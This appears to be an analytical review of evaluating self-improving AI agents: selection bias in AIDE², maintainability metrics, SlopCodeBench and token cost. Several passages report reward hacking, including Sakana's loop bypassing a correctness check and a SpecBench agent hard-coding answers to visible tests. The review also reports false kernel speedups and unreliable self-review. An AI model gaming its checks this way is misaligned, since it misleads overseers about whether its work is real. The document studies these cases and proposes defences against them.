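AIDE², from Weco AI, uses private scores for selection and then tests the result on separate benchmarks. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as two nested loops. The inner agent works on AI research tasks, such as training a model or improving an algorithm. It sees a public score while it works, then submits one solution, which the system scores on private data. The outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code, and the outer loop keeps a rewrite only if its average private score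 beats the best so far. Every version gets the same dollar budget for each task, so a rewrite can't score higher by spending more.

In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the loop kept seven. The average private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The private data affected these decisions, because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current agent on the public score.

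However, the outer agent sees the private scores of all earlier versions, so they serve as tuning scores for the outer loop, and its rule for keeping a rewrite includes no noise band. By the calculation used earlier for autoresearch, 99 useless rewrites would produce about four kept changes, or slightly fewer if some crash. AIDE² kept seven in the main run and two and four in two repeats, so these counts are weak evidence of progress. The size of the increase, 0.075, is better evidence, because it is well above the differences of 0.004 to 0.007 that Srikanth and colleagues regard as noise.

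Some of that increase may have come from a scoring fix rather than better research. On one task, the private scoring script crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. The patch was legitimate, but it could raise the score without improving any solution.

The most informative results come from four benchmarks that had no influence on the loop. This table lists each figure followed by its standard error.

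| Benchmark | Starting agent | Version from step 47 | Version from step 85 | Weco's human-built agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ALE-Bench (contest algorithms) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
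| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

Both later versions beat the starting agent on every benchmark, including weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. This is good evidence of a general improvement, but the last two accepted rewrites clearly helped only on ALE-Bench.

The final version's results against the human-built agent, which Weco's staff developed over two years, are less impressive than they first look. The two tie on FML-Bench, and the final version leads by about one standard error on MLE-Bench. Its lead on ALE-Bench is large, but the human-built agent did no better there than the simple starting agent. The weather result comes from a single task with three runs per agent.

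Weco also has a commercial interest in the outcome. AI Engineer's *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* describes the company's platform, which repeatedly writes and tests code for customers. The human-built agent is the one Weco uses in production, so the company was comparing two of its own systems, and an independent replication would be very valuable.

An agent can score well on held-out tasks even if some of the loop's changes had no effect. The final agent has a rule meant to stop it from choosing a solution that scored well by luck. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the held-out runs and found that this rule had never changed which solution the agent chose. The rule subtracts a penalty from each score, but the penalty can't change the candidates' ranking.

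### Sakana's withdrawn speedup

New tasks are of limited help if the agent can exploit the same grader flaw on all of them. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a loop that writes kernels, small programs that run calculations on a GPU. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reports the company's claim that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

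The loop's score had been rising, but users soon ran its kernels outside the grader. *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* (TechCrunch, 2025) reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. The company apologised, strengthened its grader and said it would revise the results.

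Sakana's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), gives examples of kernels that pass the checks in KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, with false speedups of 50 to 120 times. It also introduces a stricter test. According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), excluding the affected tasks reduces the average speedup in that work from 3.13 times to 1.49 times.

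Later researchers have had to account for the same problem. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) set out to compare its kernels with Sakana's public archive of about 30,000. For each problem, the researchers reviewed the fastest kernel the archive marked as correct, and if it gamed the test, they moved on to the next fastest. Checking a random sample would have been much less useful, because sorting by speed brings false speedups to the top.

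### Hidden tests of the same program

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), also from Weco, measured the problem more systematically. It has 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. Hidden tests then combine those features, as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. A reference program passes every test, so the hidden tests are possible to pass.

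The measure is the gap

Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap between visible and hidden test scores was still 43 to 48 points under each of three search methods, including one modelled on autoresearch. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

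In the most extreme case, a C compiler, an agent wrote a 2,900-line program that recognised the visible test inputs and returned stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search selected the later program because it scored higher on the visible tests.

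Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but that term is too broad because deliberate exploits were rare by their own classification. More often, the features worked separately but not together, as in a database that passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Some gap is normal even without exploits. If each feature works 95% of the time, independently of the others, a test that needs five of them will pass about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The gap shows how much the visible tests overstate the program's quality, but someone has to read the code to find out why.

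A compiler that Claude built under human supervision also did worse on hidden tests, passing 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs, which the compiler accepted when it should have reported an error. Its developers had relied on a large test suite that contained only valid programs, so the suite couldn't reveal the missing error checks. The gap appeared even though nobody had exploited the tests.

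Making the visible tests more thorough has had mixed results. Adding tests that combine features cut the gap for one database task from 35 points to 9. More thorough testing widened the gap for the C compiler by 25 points and barely changed it for several other tasks.

### More searching and self-review

An earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, looked at how the problem changes during a search. Agents optimised GPU kernels using a speed test of each kernel in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into full training runs. The share of tasks that showed a speedup in isolation but none in training rose from 26.4% after 10 optimisation steps to 57.8% after 100.

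These figures probably overstate the amount of cheating, because an honest speedup may be too small to detect in a full training run if the kernel does only a small part of the work. But the increase still matters when deciding how long to let a loop run, because the later steps were adding speedups that users would not notice.

The same study asked agents to review their own progress for signs of reward hacking. When each new best score triggered a review, the rate of reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% for kernels but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm contests. Reviews after a random 15% of steps also helped with kernels, but reviews after 10% or 20% did not. Because the effects are so inconsistent, self-review can't replace an outside check.

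AIDE² reports a more hopeful result on a similar kernel test. Srikanth and colleagues counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel crashed in training or kept less than half of its isolated speedup. The rate was 55% for the starting agent, 39% for the version from step 47 and 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for Weco's human-built agent. Kernel writing was not among the tasks used to select rewrites. Private scoring may have favoured agents whose solutions hold up outside the visible test, but the final agent also received a standing reminder that hidden data would decide its score. The researchers don't know which change was responsible. There were only 38 cases, so the drop from 55% to 32% is a difference of about nine cases.

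Controls on the test environment are more dependable than instructions not to cheat, which Shah and Kathrotia say reduce casual shortcuts but don't enforce anything. They recommend keeping the grading code and logs in read-only storage that the agent can't reach, removing any reference solutions from its environment, and confirming that newly added code runs, since unused code can pass a test by luck. The US standards agency NIST also warns that graders have to resist gaming, especially when the agent can run code or use the internet.

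### What a held-out gain leaves open

Two benchmarks can look different and still reward the same habits. In the RRSI experiments, Gemini 3.5 Flash graded Harvey LAB and APEX-Agents and contributed half of the JobBench score. Tuning could therefore fit a harness to that judge's preferences and raise its scores on the new tasks too. GDPval used three other models as judges and still showed a gain of 3.5 points, so the shared judge can't easily explain the whole result. Using a different judge for the final test is a simple precaution.

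Even a task hidden from the loop may appear, along with its solution, in the model's training data. The bugs in SWE-bench Verified, for instance, come from public projects. If the old and new harnesses run the same model, memorized answers should raise both scores, so much of the effect cancels out unless the new harness is better at getting the model to recall them. The held-out benchmark may also be in the training data of the model proposing the edits, which could lead it to write changes that happen to suit that benchmark. Tasks written after the model's training ended avoid both problems.

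Held-out tasks also become less reliable with reuse. AIDE²'s four outside benchmarks were new to the loop, but they will no longer be held out if Weco uses the results to decide which version to develop further. The same problem develops more slowly when researchers compare many methods on the same benchmarks, even if no single loop ever sees the tasks.

A small set of reserved tasks can stop giving a fair test within one project. If a team tests 20 equally good harnesses on it and picks the highest scorer, the apparent gain is false, as it is when a loop keeps the luckiest edit. With 40 tasks and an even chance of success on each, that false gain averages about 15 percentage points. A team can delay this problem by choosing a single candidate before running the reserved tasks and by recording each time anyone looks at the results. Once those results influence another edit, the next version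 needs new tasks.

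## Measuring whether the code gets harder to maintain

Held-out tests check what a program does, so two programs can pass the same tests even though one takes an hour to extend and the other takes a week. An improvement loop could therefore pass every check described so far and still leave its codebase less maintainable, meaning harder to correct, adapt or extend. Researchers measure maintainability by scoring the structure of the code, or by having a person or an agent change the code and recording how it goes. Scoring takes little effort, but it is only useful if the score predicts later trouble.

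### The classical measures

Cyclomatic complexity (CC), which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, counts the independent paths through a function. It equals the number of decision points, such as `if` statements and loops, plus one. A function with a CC of 15 needs 15 tests to cover every independent path, so CC is a reasonable guide to how hard a function is to test. It is less useful for measuring complexity separately from length, because long functions usually contain more branches.

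Duplication is the share of the code that repeats code elsewhere in the project. Repeated code creates a risk that someone will fix a bug in one copy and overlook the others.

The maintainability index, from the early 1990s, combines several measures into one score. A common version is

171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 CC − 16.2 ln L,

where L is the average number of lines in a function and V is its Halstead volume, which depends on how many operators and variables it uses. A higher score is better. If functions double in length and volume, the index drops by about 15 points. Extra branches alone would have to raise the average CC by about 64 to do the same damage. The index is therefore mostly a measure of size.

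Newer commercial scores are based on specific faults. CodeHealth, from the company CodeScene, starts each file at 10 and subtracts points for more than 25 "code smells", such as deeply nested conditions. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work on 39 proprietary codebases. In that work, files with low scores took considerably longer to develop and contained more defects. Borg works for CodeScene, which sells CodeHealth.

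Churn measures how much the code has changed rather than its current state. In 2005, Nachiappan Nagappan and Thomas Ball compared the churn of components in Windows Server 2003 with the defects later found in them. The raw number of changed lines predicted defects poorly. Relative churn divides the changes by quantities such as the component's size, so changing 500 lines counts for more in a 1,000-line component than in a 100,000-line one, where it is routine maintenance. Relative churn predicted defects well, and a set of these measures separated fault-prone components from the rest with 89% accuracy.

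Relative churn is easy to calculate when an improvement loop commits its accepted edits, but its link to defects may be weaker for agents than for people. When people keep rewriting a component, it is often because they are struggling with it, but an agent may rewrite a whole file just because it usually edits that way.

### How SlopCodeBench works

Most coding benchmarks start each task from code that people wrote, so an agent never has to build on its own earlier decisions. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) requires this in 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from a specification. At each later one, it receives new requirements and has to extend its own code without any memory of the earlier conversation.

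One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. The first version only has to search Python files for text. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches based on the structure of the code, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through its first version will have to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

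The specifications describe only the program's external behaviour, so the agent decides how to organise the code. It never sees the tests. Each checkpoint's tests include all the tests from earlier checkpoints.

Orlanski and colleagues track two properties of the code. The first, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already too complex. Each function has a mass,

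mass = CC × √SLOC,

where SLOC is its number of source lines. The square root makes length count for less than branching. Then

erosion = (mass of functions with CC above 10) / (mass of all functions).

Consider a program with three functions:

| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| B | 15 | 100 | 150 |
| C | 6 | 25 | 30 |

Only B exceeds the threshold, so erosion is 150/196, or 77%.

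In a program this small, erosion is very sensitive to the threshold. If B had a CC of 10, erosion would be zero, and one more branch would raise it to 71%. An agent could also reduce erosion to zero by splitting B into two 50-line functions with a CC of 8 each. That might make the program clearer, or it might divide one piece of logic at an arbitrary point. So erosion is more useful for monitoring a loop than as a score for the loop to improve.

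The second property is verbosity:

verbosity = (lines flagged as wasteful or cloned) / (all lines).

The published study uses 137 rules to flag wasteful patterns, such as copying a list without changing it or creating a variable that the code uses only once. A line that is both flagged and cloned counts once.

### How the agents' code changed

Fifteen models attempted the benchmark, and none completed a problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. This measure can penalise an early mistake repeatedly, because earlier tests still apply at later checkpoints. If only the new tests at each checkpoint are counted, GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints.

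Erosion rose during 77% of runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of functions with a CC of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program by Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 and its CC from 13 to 92, which multiplied its mass by about 18. The first version used a standard library to read the user's options. The last version handled seven options by hand, with two nearly identical branches for each, and the agent never moved the repeated logic into a shared function.

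Copying also explains most of the growth in verbosity. The share of duplicated code nearly doubled, while the density of flagged patterns hardly changed.

The average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2 times from the first to the last. Worsening code could contribute to this rise, but later checkpoints also involve larger programs, so the agent has more to read even if the code is in good shape.

To check whether this is normal, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 public Python repositories at up to 30 points in their histories. The human repositories averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents' programs. Only 18 repositories were more verbose than the average agent program. One of these was Hugging Face's Transformers library, which contains a separate implementation for each family of models, so a high score can also reflect a design choice.

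The difference in levels is large, but the evidence for a difference in decay is weaker. Verbosity also rose in 68% of the human repositories, not far below the agents' 75.5%, and erosion rose in 53%. The agents' scores worsened five to seven times as fast per step, but the steps aren't equivalent. An agent's step is a substantial new set of requirements, and in the early stages it changed nearly every line of the program. A human step is the gap between two randomly chosen commits to a project that may be years old. A fairer test would have people work through the same 36 problems.

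The agents' instructions also matter, because the standard prompt instructs them to write a program that fully meets the specification and adds that this is all they need to do. Programmers would rarely get that instruction for a codebase their employer intended to keep.

### What a better prompt changes

Orlanski and colleagues also tried a prompt that asks for clean code and lists habits to avoid, including oversized functions, trivial wrappers and variables used only once. Their abstract puts the reduction in initial erosion and verbosity at up to a third, while the body of the paper gives up to 62.3% for initial erosion. The averages over whole runs show that a third is about right for verbosity but too low for erosion:

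| Model | Erosion, standard → quality prompt | Verbosity, standard → quality prompt | Checkpoints passed, standard → quality prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

With the quality prompt, erosion fell by 34% to 57%. GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 then averaged less erosion than the human repositories, and GPT 5.5 was close to them on verbosity. The headline finding that agents' code is twice as eroded as people's therefore applies to agents that were not told to write good code.

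The prompt mostly lowered the starting point. The code still got worse at about the same rate, an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint across the prompts. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved slightly between the first checkpoint and the last.

The quality prompt and a plan-first prompt raised the cost per checkpoint by 12% on average. GPT 5.5 also passed about 11 fewer checkpoints with the quality prompt, although some of that loss may be luck because there was only one run for each prompt. The quality prompt names several of the patterns that the verbosity rules detect, so part of the improvement in code quality may come from avoiding those particular patterns.

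Newer models don't necessarily write cleaner code. Erosion fell from 0.73 to 0.49 between GPT 5.2 Codex and GPT 5.5, among OpenAI's main models, but rose slightly among Anthropic's, from 0.70 for Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7. In October 2026, those were still the newest models from either company on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, so these results are weak evidence about the current generation. The closest benchmark on the same site, LibraryDesignBench, tests how well agents design code libraries for other agents to use. Opus 5.5 leads it with 48.9%, but it doesn't measure how code changes over repeated extensions.

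The leaderboard's verbosity figures are also lower than the paper's (0.27 against 0.32 for GPT 5.5), and the leaderboard describes a larger set of rules. Verbosity scores are only comparable when they come from the same version of the rules.

### Evidence from real projects

Benchmark programs have no users or maintainers. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) instead studied 806 public GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. The study dated each project's adoption from Cursor's configuration files and compared these projects with 1,380 similar ones that had not adopted it.

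Their method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in each adopting project after adoption and subtracts the change in comparable projects over the same months. This removes trends that affect all projects, such as a general slowdown in open-source work. It relies on the assumption that, without adoption, the two groups would have continued to develop in parallel, as they did in the months before.

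Adopting projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Code complexity rose by 41.6% on average and warnings from an automated code checker by 30.3%, and both increases persisted. Duplication rose by 7%, but this increase could be due to chance.

The projects had more of these problems mainly because they had more code. A second analysis tracked how size, speed and quality affected one another from month to month. Once it accounted for the size of the codebase, adopting Cursor no longer had a detectable effect on warnings, but it still made the code about 9% more complex than its size would predict.

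He and colleagues also estimated how much complexity slows later work. Their coefficient is −0.718. If complexity and lines added are both logarithms, as the paper's other calculations imply, doubling a project's complexity reduces the lines added in the next month by about 39% (2^−0.718 ≈ 0.61). The paper's text gives 64.5%, which doesn't match the coefficient. By the same calculation, the observed 41.6% rise in complexity would slow a project by about 22%, which is too little to cancel the initial burst of speed. He and colleagues accept that debt alone probably can't explain the slowdown and suggest that many developers became frustrated and stopped using the tool.

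*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), a controlled experiment, found no harm to maintainability. Its 151 participants, nearly all professional developers, worked on a Java web application in two phases. In the first, participants added a feature, some with an AI assistant and some without. The assistant cut the median completion time by 30.7%. In the second, new participants each extended a randomly assigned version of that code without AI. Those who inherited AI-assisted code took about as long as the others and produced code of similar quality.

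The two studies' results can be reconciled. Each participant in the experiment inherited one feature that a developer had supervised, so little code could accumulate, while the Cursor projects accumulated code for months. Both studies used tools from 2024 and early 2025, before agents commonly worked for hours without supervision.

The more recent *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracked contributions from five autonomous coding agents after popular public projects had accepted them. The agents' contributions contained suspicious security patterns no more often than people's, and they needed no more follow-up work per line. The odds that a project later reversed a contribution varied greatly between agents. Relative to the same baseline, they were half as high for the best agent and 31% higher for the worst. The researchers note that people may have been giving the agents small, well-defined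 tasks.

Measuring follow-up work per line can miss a growing maintenance burden if agents write more lines for the same job. At the same amount of follow-up work per line, code that is twice as long needs twice the maintenance. In *LoopsBench*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 112 long projects from public software, university courses and published research, with more than 5,300 separately testable parts. On parts that the agents completed successfully, their changes were 1.58 to 2.54 times as long as the reference solutions. A reference solution is only one way to write a program, but all six agent systems wrote much longer code.

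LoopsBench also measures maintenance trouble more directly than a structural score can. It keeps testing each completed part while the agent works on later ones, which shows when new work breaks old features. Claude Code broke 7.1% of the parts it had completed, and Codex broke 4.8%. The simplest agent system broke only 0.2%, but it had completed few parts that it could break, so a low regression rate should be read alongside the number of working features. The agents also wrote far fewer tests than the original projects contain, which left their earlier work less protected. They didn't receive the results of the benchmark's tests as they worked, so a team that reports each failure to its agents should see fewer regressions.

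### The C compiler

An Anthropic experiment in autonomous programming had the same problem on a larger scale. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, described in February 2026 how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a processor can run. Each agent ran in a loop, picking a task, working on it and merging the result into the shared code. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of most test suites.

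Near the end of the project, new features began to break existing ones frequently. Carlini added a continuous-integration pipeline, which runs the tests on every change, and enforced it strictly so that new commits couldn't break existing code. This helped, but when he tried to remove the compiler's remaining limitations, new features and bug fixes still often broke something else. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's ability.

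Carlini's agents often rewrote functions that already existed, so he assigned one agent to merge duplicates. He assigned another to criticise the overall design. He still rated the code well below what an expert would write. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system and the Swift language, was fairly impressed. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes him comparing it to "a competent textbook implementation" of the kind a strong undergraduate team might produce.

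An expert can thus approve of a program's structure even when the agents that wrote it are struggling to change it. Decay in the code may not explain the struggle, because the features left until last were also the hardest. One required the compiler's output for an old 16-bit processor mode to fit into 32 kilobytes, and the agents' version took more than 60. Telling the two causes apart would require comparing how often changes of similar difficulty broke something early and late in the project, and Carlini does not report those counts.

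### Whether agents suffer from messy code

Most classical measures exist to protect human readers. An agent can read a 240-line function in seconds and doesn't get bored with editing five copies of the same code. If agents do all the future work on a codebase, erosion might be a matter of taste.

SlopCodeBench offers a direct test. Orlanski and colleagues calculated how well each property of the code at one checkpoint predicted the agent's pass rate and cost at the next:

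| Property of the current code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |
| Highest CC of any function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Share of cloned lines | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| Flagged patterns per line | −0.052 | 0.151 |

Erosion had almost no relationship with later failures and only a weak one with cost. It accounted for about 3% of the variation in cost (the squared correlation), compared with about 25% for lines of code. Changing the CC threshold or the way mass depends on length didn't make erosion a strong predictor of failures or cost.

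These correlations are strong evidence against using erosion to forecast an agent's performance, because the line count and the CC of the single worst function both predicted it better. They don't prove that size causes the extra cost, since the number of lines grows as a problem progresses and later requirements may be harder.

*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on six pairs of codebases. The two codebases in each pair behaved the same but differed in quality. For three pairs, agents made a clean codebase messier by merging helper functions into larger ones, copying logic and adding dead code. For the other three, agents cleaned up a messy codebase. Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks, ten times each in both the clean and messy versions, and hidden tests checked the results.

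The agent's pass rate was 91.3% on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code. On the cleaner code, it used 7.1% fewer input tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells the analyser they used to define clean code. Their finding that cleaner code made little difference to the pass rate is more credible because it goes against their employer's commercial interest.

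The reduction in token use is less certain. The agent used fewer tokens on the cleaner code in 16 of the 27 tasks that involved code of differing quality, and more in the other 11. Chance could easily produce that split if quality had no effect. On six control tasks, where both sides had the same code, token use still differed by 3.8%. The agent already passed over 90% of the tests, so the experiment could show little about whether clean code helps it complete tasks it would otherwise fail.

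Whether cleaner code saves tokens seems to depend on the kind of mess. When a task involved several parts of a program, the agent used 10.7% fewer tokens on the cleaner version. When a task involved a single very complex function, the sort that raises erosion, the agent used 1.8% more on the cleaner version. Breaking up such a function saves the agent from reading all of it, but leaves more pieces to find and edit.

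Two examples show when breaking up a function helps. In one project, the cleanup replaced conditional blocks of several hundred lines with short, descriptively named functions. The agent could search for the right name and used 35% fewer tokens on a task there. In another, the cleanup added helper functions but left the central logic as it was, and the agent used 8% more tokens. Both changes would satisfy a rule that rewards smaller functions, but only the first made the relevant code easier to find.

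Gullstrand Heander and colleagues measured how many tokens agents use when reviewing code rather than extending it. They took 465 changes that agents had proposed to public projects and had the same team of five agents review and fix each one, using three different models. Each additional CodeHealth point was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% lower token use. A typical healthy change in their sample, at 9.7 points, would therefore take about 22% to 35% fewer tokens than a typical unhealthy one, at 2.8.

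The relationship with CodeHealth disappeared once the researchers adjusted for file size, though the size of the change didn't explain it. They think poor code leads to large files, which then take more tokens to review. But file size alone might both lower the CodeHealth score and increase token use, with no separate role for quality. Either way, tidying up names or nesting probably won't save many tokens if the files stay the same length.

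Some evidence suggests that poor code makes agents fail more often. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI tools were significantly less likely to break healthy code than unhealthy code when restructuring it. Restructuring is a narrower task than adding features, but the result matters for loops that periodically clean up their own code. In the review study, having an agent act on all the review comments at once left the median CodeHealth score unchanged, so a cleanup step may do little to improve the code.

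Overall, the objection is right about erosion but mostly wrong about size. Agents seem to cope with complicated functions, but they tend to write more lines than necessary, and every extra line adds to what they have to read. A loop's operators should therefore worry more about a codebase that doubles in size without doing much more than about one with complicated functions. The exception is code that people still need to check, because they are less likely to check code that is hard to read. Carlini, who used to test software for security flaws, says the prospect of programmers deploying software they have never personally verified is a real concern.

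### Measuring the next change directly

Structural scores predict so little about agents that having an agent make the next change is a more reliable test. A team can adapt Trivedi and Schmitt's method by saving a copy of the codebase before the improvement loop starts. The same agent then adds the same new features to the old and new versions, and hidden tests check the results. If the agent uses more tokens, fails more often or breaks more existing features in the new version, the loop has made the code harder to maintain.

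The tasks should be ones the agent completes perhaps half the time, since a pass rate near 0% or 100% can't move much in one direction. They also have to make sense for both versions of the code, which rules out extending a feature that the loop added, because the old version doesn't have it.

Token use varies so much between runs that detecting small effects takes many of them. In Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment, the highest input token count among ten identical attempts was typically about 2.5 times the lowest. For ten draws from a bell curve, the range averages about three standard deviations, so this spread implies a standard deviation of roughly 30% of the mean. By the rule given earlier for comparing two noisy versions, detecting a 7% difference takes about 270 runs of each version, while detecting a 35% difference takes about eight. A small team can therefore detect serious damage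 at reasonable cost, but not the gradual increase that one night's edits might cause.

This test is worth running every few weeks, with easier measurements in between. Total lines of code, relative churn and the number of previously passing tests that each edit breaks are easy to get from version control and an automated test suite. None of them is conclusive. For example, a large deletion can be a real improvement but will look like heavy churn. But if the code keeps growing and changing while the held-out score stays flat, the loop is probably producing churn in the sense of change without progress.

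Adding a single feature can't show whether problems accumulate. To test that, the agent has to extend each version several times, as in SlopCodeBench, and the code must still pass all the earlier tests. A one-step test would miss the difference if both versions were equally easy to change at first but the new one began to lose old features by the third or fourth extension.

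## Counting the cost of finding each improvement

A loop can use more resources than its improvements are worth, even if the resulting agent solves more tasks. It uses resources to write and test every candidate, including those it rejects, but an improvement brings a benefit only when the agent uses it on later work.

### The RSI tax

Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured the cost of the work and the cost of the search together. They define the tax as all the tokens a system spends on proposing, testing and writing updates, whether or not it adopts them. The tax rate compares this with the tokens spent on the tasks themselves:

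N_RSI / N_task.

At a rate of 100%, the system spends as much on improving itself as on working. The "RSI" in the name is loose, because the experiment didn't test whether an improved agent is better at producing the next improvement.

The agents worked through streams of tasks, as they might in real use. The researchers scored each task before the system could learn from it, so an update could only help with later tasks. One stream had 105 programming tasks, 15 from each of seven repositories, and the agents started over with each repository. The other had the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1.

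The study compared six methods, each with two models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna). One was an agent that never changed. ReasoningBank stores lessons from past tasks and retrieves them later, EvoSkill writes and tests reusable instructions called skills, and Meta-Harness and RRSI rewrite the harness. The researchers added a baseline called Simple Reflection with Notes (SRN). After every four tasks, the model reads excerpts from any recent failures and revises a single note of at most 2,048 tokens, which the agent reads before each task. SRN never tests whether the new note is better than the old one.

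These are the results for DeepSeek on the command-line stream, with tokens in millions:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens on tasks | Tax | Total tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unchanged agent | 69.7% | 185.6 | 0 | 185.6 |
| ReasoningBank | 69.7% | 190.3 | 8.6 | 198.9 |
| RRSI | 74.2% | 187.4 | 418.3 | 605.8 |
| EvoSkill | 71.9% | 182.3 | 716.5 | 898.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 77.5% | 184.1 | 578.4 | 762.6 |
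| SRN | 78.7% | 214.4 | 0.3 | 214.7 |

Meta-Harness produced agents that used fewer tokens on the tasks than SRN's did, so it would look more efficient if the search were left out. With the search included, it used about 3.6 times as many tokens as SRN. Compared with the unchanged agent, Meta-Harness solved seven more tasks, using about 82 million extra tokens for each, while SRN solved eight more, using 3.6 million extra tokens for each.

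SRN had the highest accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and stream, and tied with EvoSkill in the fourth. On average it used 65.6% fewer tokens than Meta-Harness, 68.2% fewer than RRSI and 71.0% fewer than EvoSkill. Those three methods had tax rates between 109% and 393%, while SRN's stayed below 0.4%.

### How strong the comparison is

Most of the accuracy differences are too small to rank the methods. With 89 tasks, the standard error of a score near 78% is up to 4.4 points, and Zhang and colleagues ran each method only once. In one setting RRSI scored 61.8%, below the unchanged agent's 66.3%, but the difference is only four tasks and could be luck.

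Each method made 388 attempts across the four settings. SRN solved 225, Meta-Harness 217, EvoSkill 210, RRSI 209, the unchanged agent 207 and ReasoningBank 203. Luck alone would typically separate two equally good methods by 7 to 14 tasks, so SRN may be no better than Meta-Harness, and it isn't clear that the three expensive methods learned anything useful.

The token differences are much more reliable. Most of the extra tokens came from rerunning tasks to test candidates, which would happen again in any repeat of the experiment.

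A fairer objection is that the study used some methods in a way their developers hadn't intended. EvoSkill was designed to test skills on a fixed set of tasks. In this study, EvoSkill and Meta-Harness tested candidates on only the latest two or four tasks, where a single success moves the score by 50 or 25 points. EvoSkill also had to retest its existing skills whenever those tasks changed, which accounted for 497 million tokens of its tax in the table above. Without that retesting, its tax would still have been 219 million tokens, more than it used on the tasks.

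Tokens are also an imperfect measure of cost. About 98% of the tax for Meta-Harness and EvoSkill was input tokens, which providers usually charge less for than output tokens. Token use can also fall while GPU time rises. The system in *Serve Now or Improve Later?* (Wei, Qian and colleagues, 2026) built reusable tools that cut its token use to 26% of the original level but raised the time its GPUs were busy to 186%. A team should count whichever resource it is short of.

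### What the tax pays for

Verification, meaning test runs of current and candidate versions, made up 74.8% of the tax for Meta-Harness, 78.1% for EvoSkill and 93.6% for RRSI. Writing the skills took only 0.2% of EvoSkill's tax. A quoted search cost can therefore mislead if it leaves out testing. *SelfSearch* (2026), for example, reports a cost of $4 to $7 for ten generations of an agent, excluding the later evaluation.

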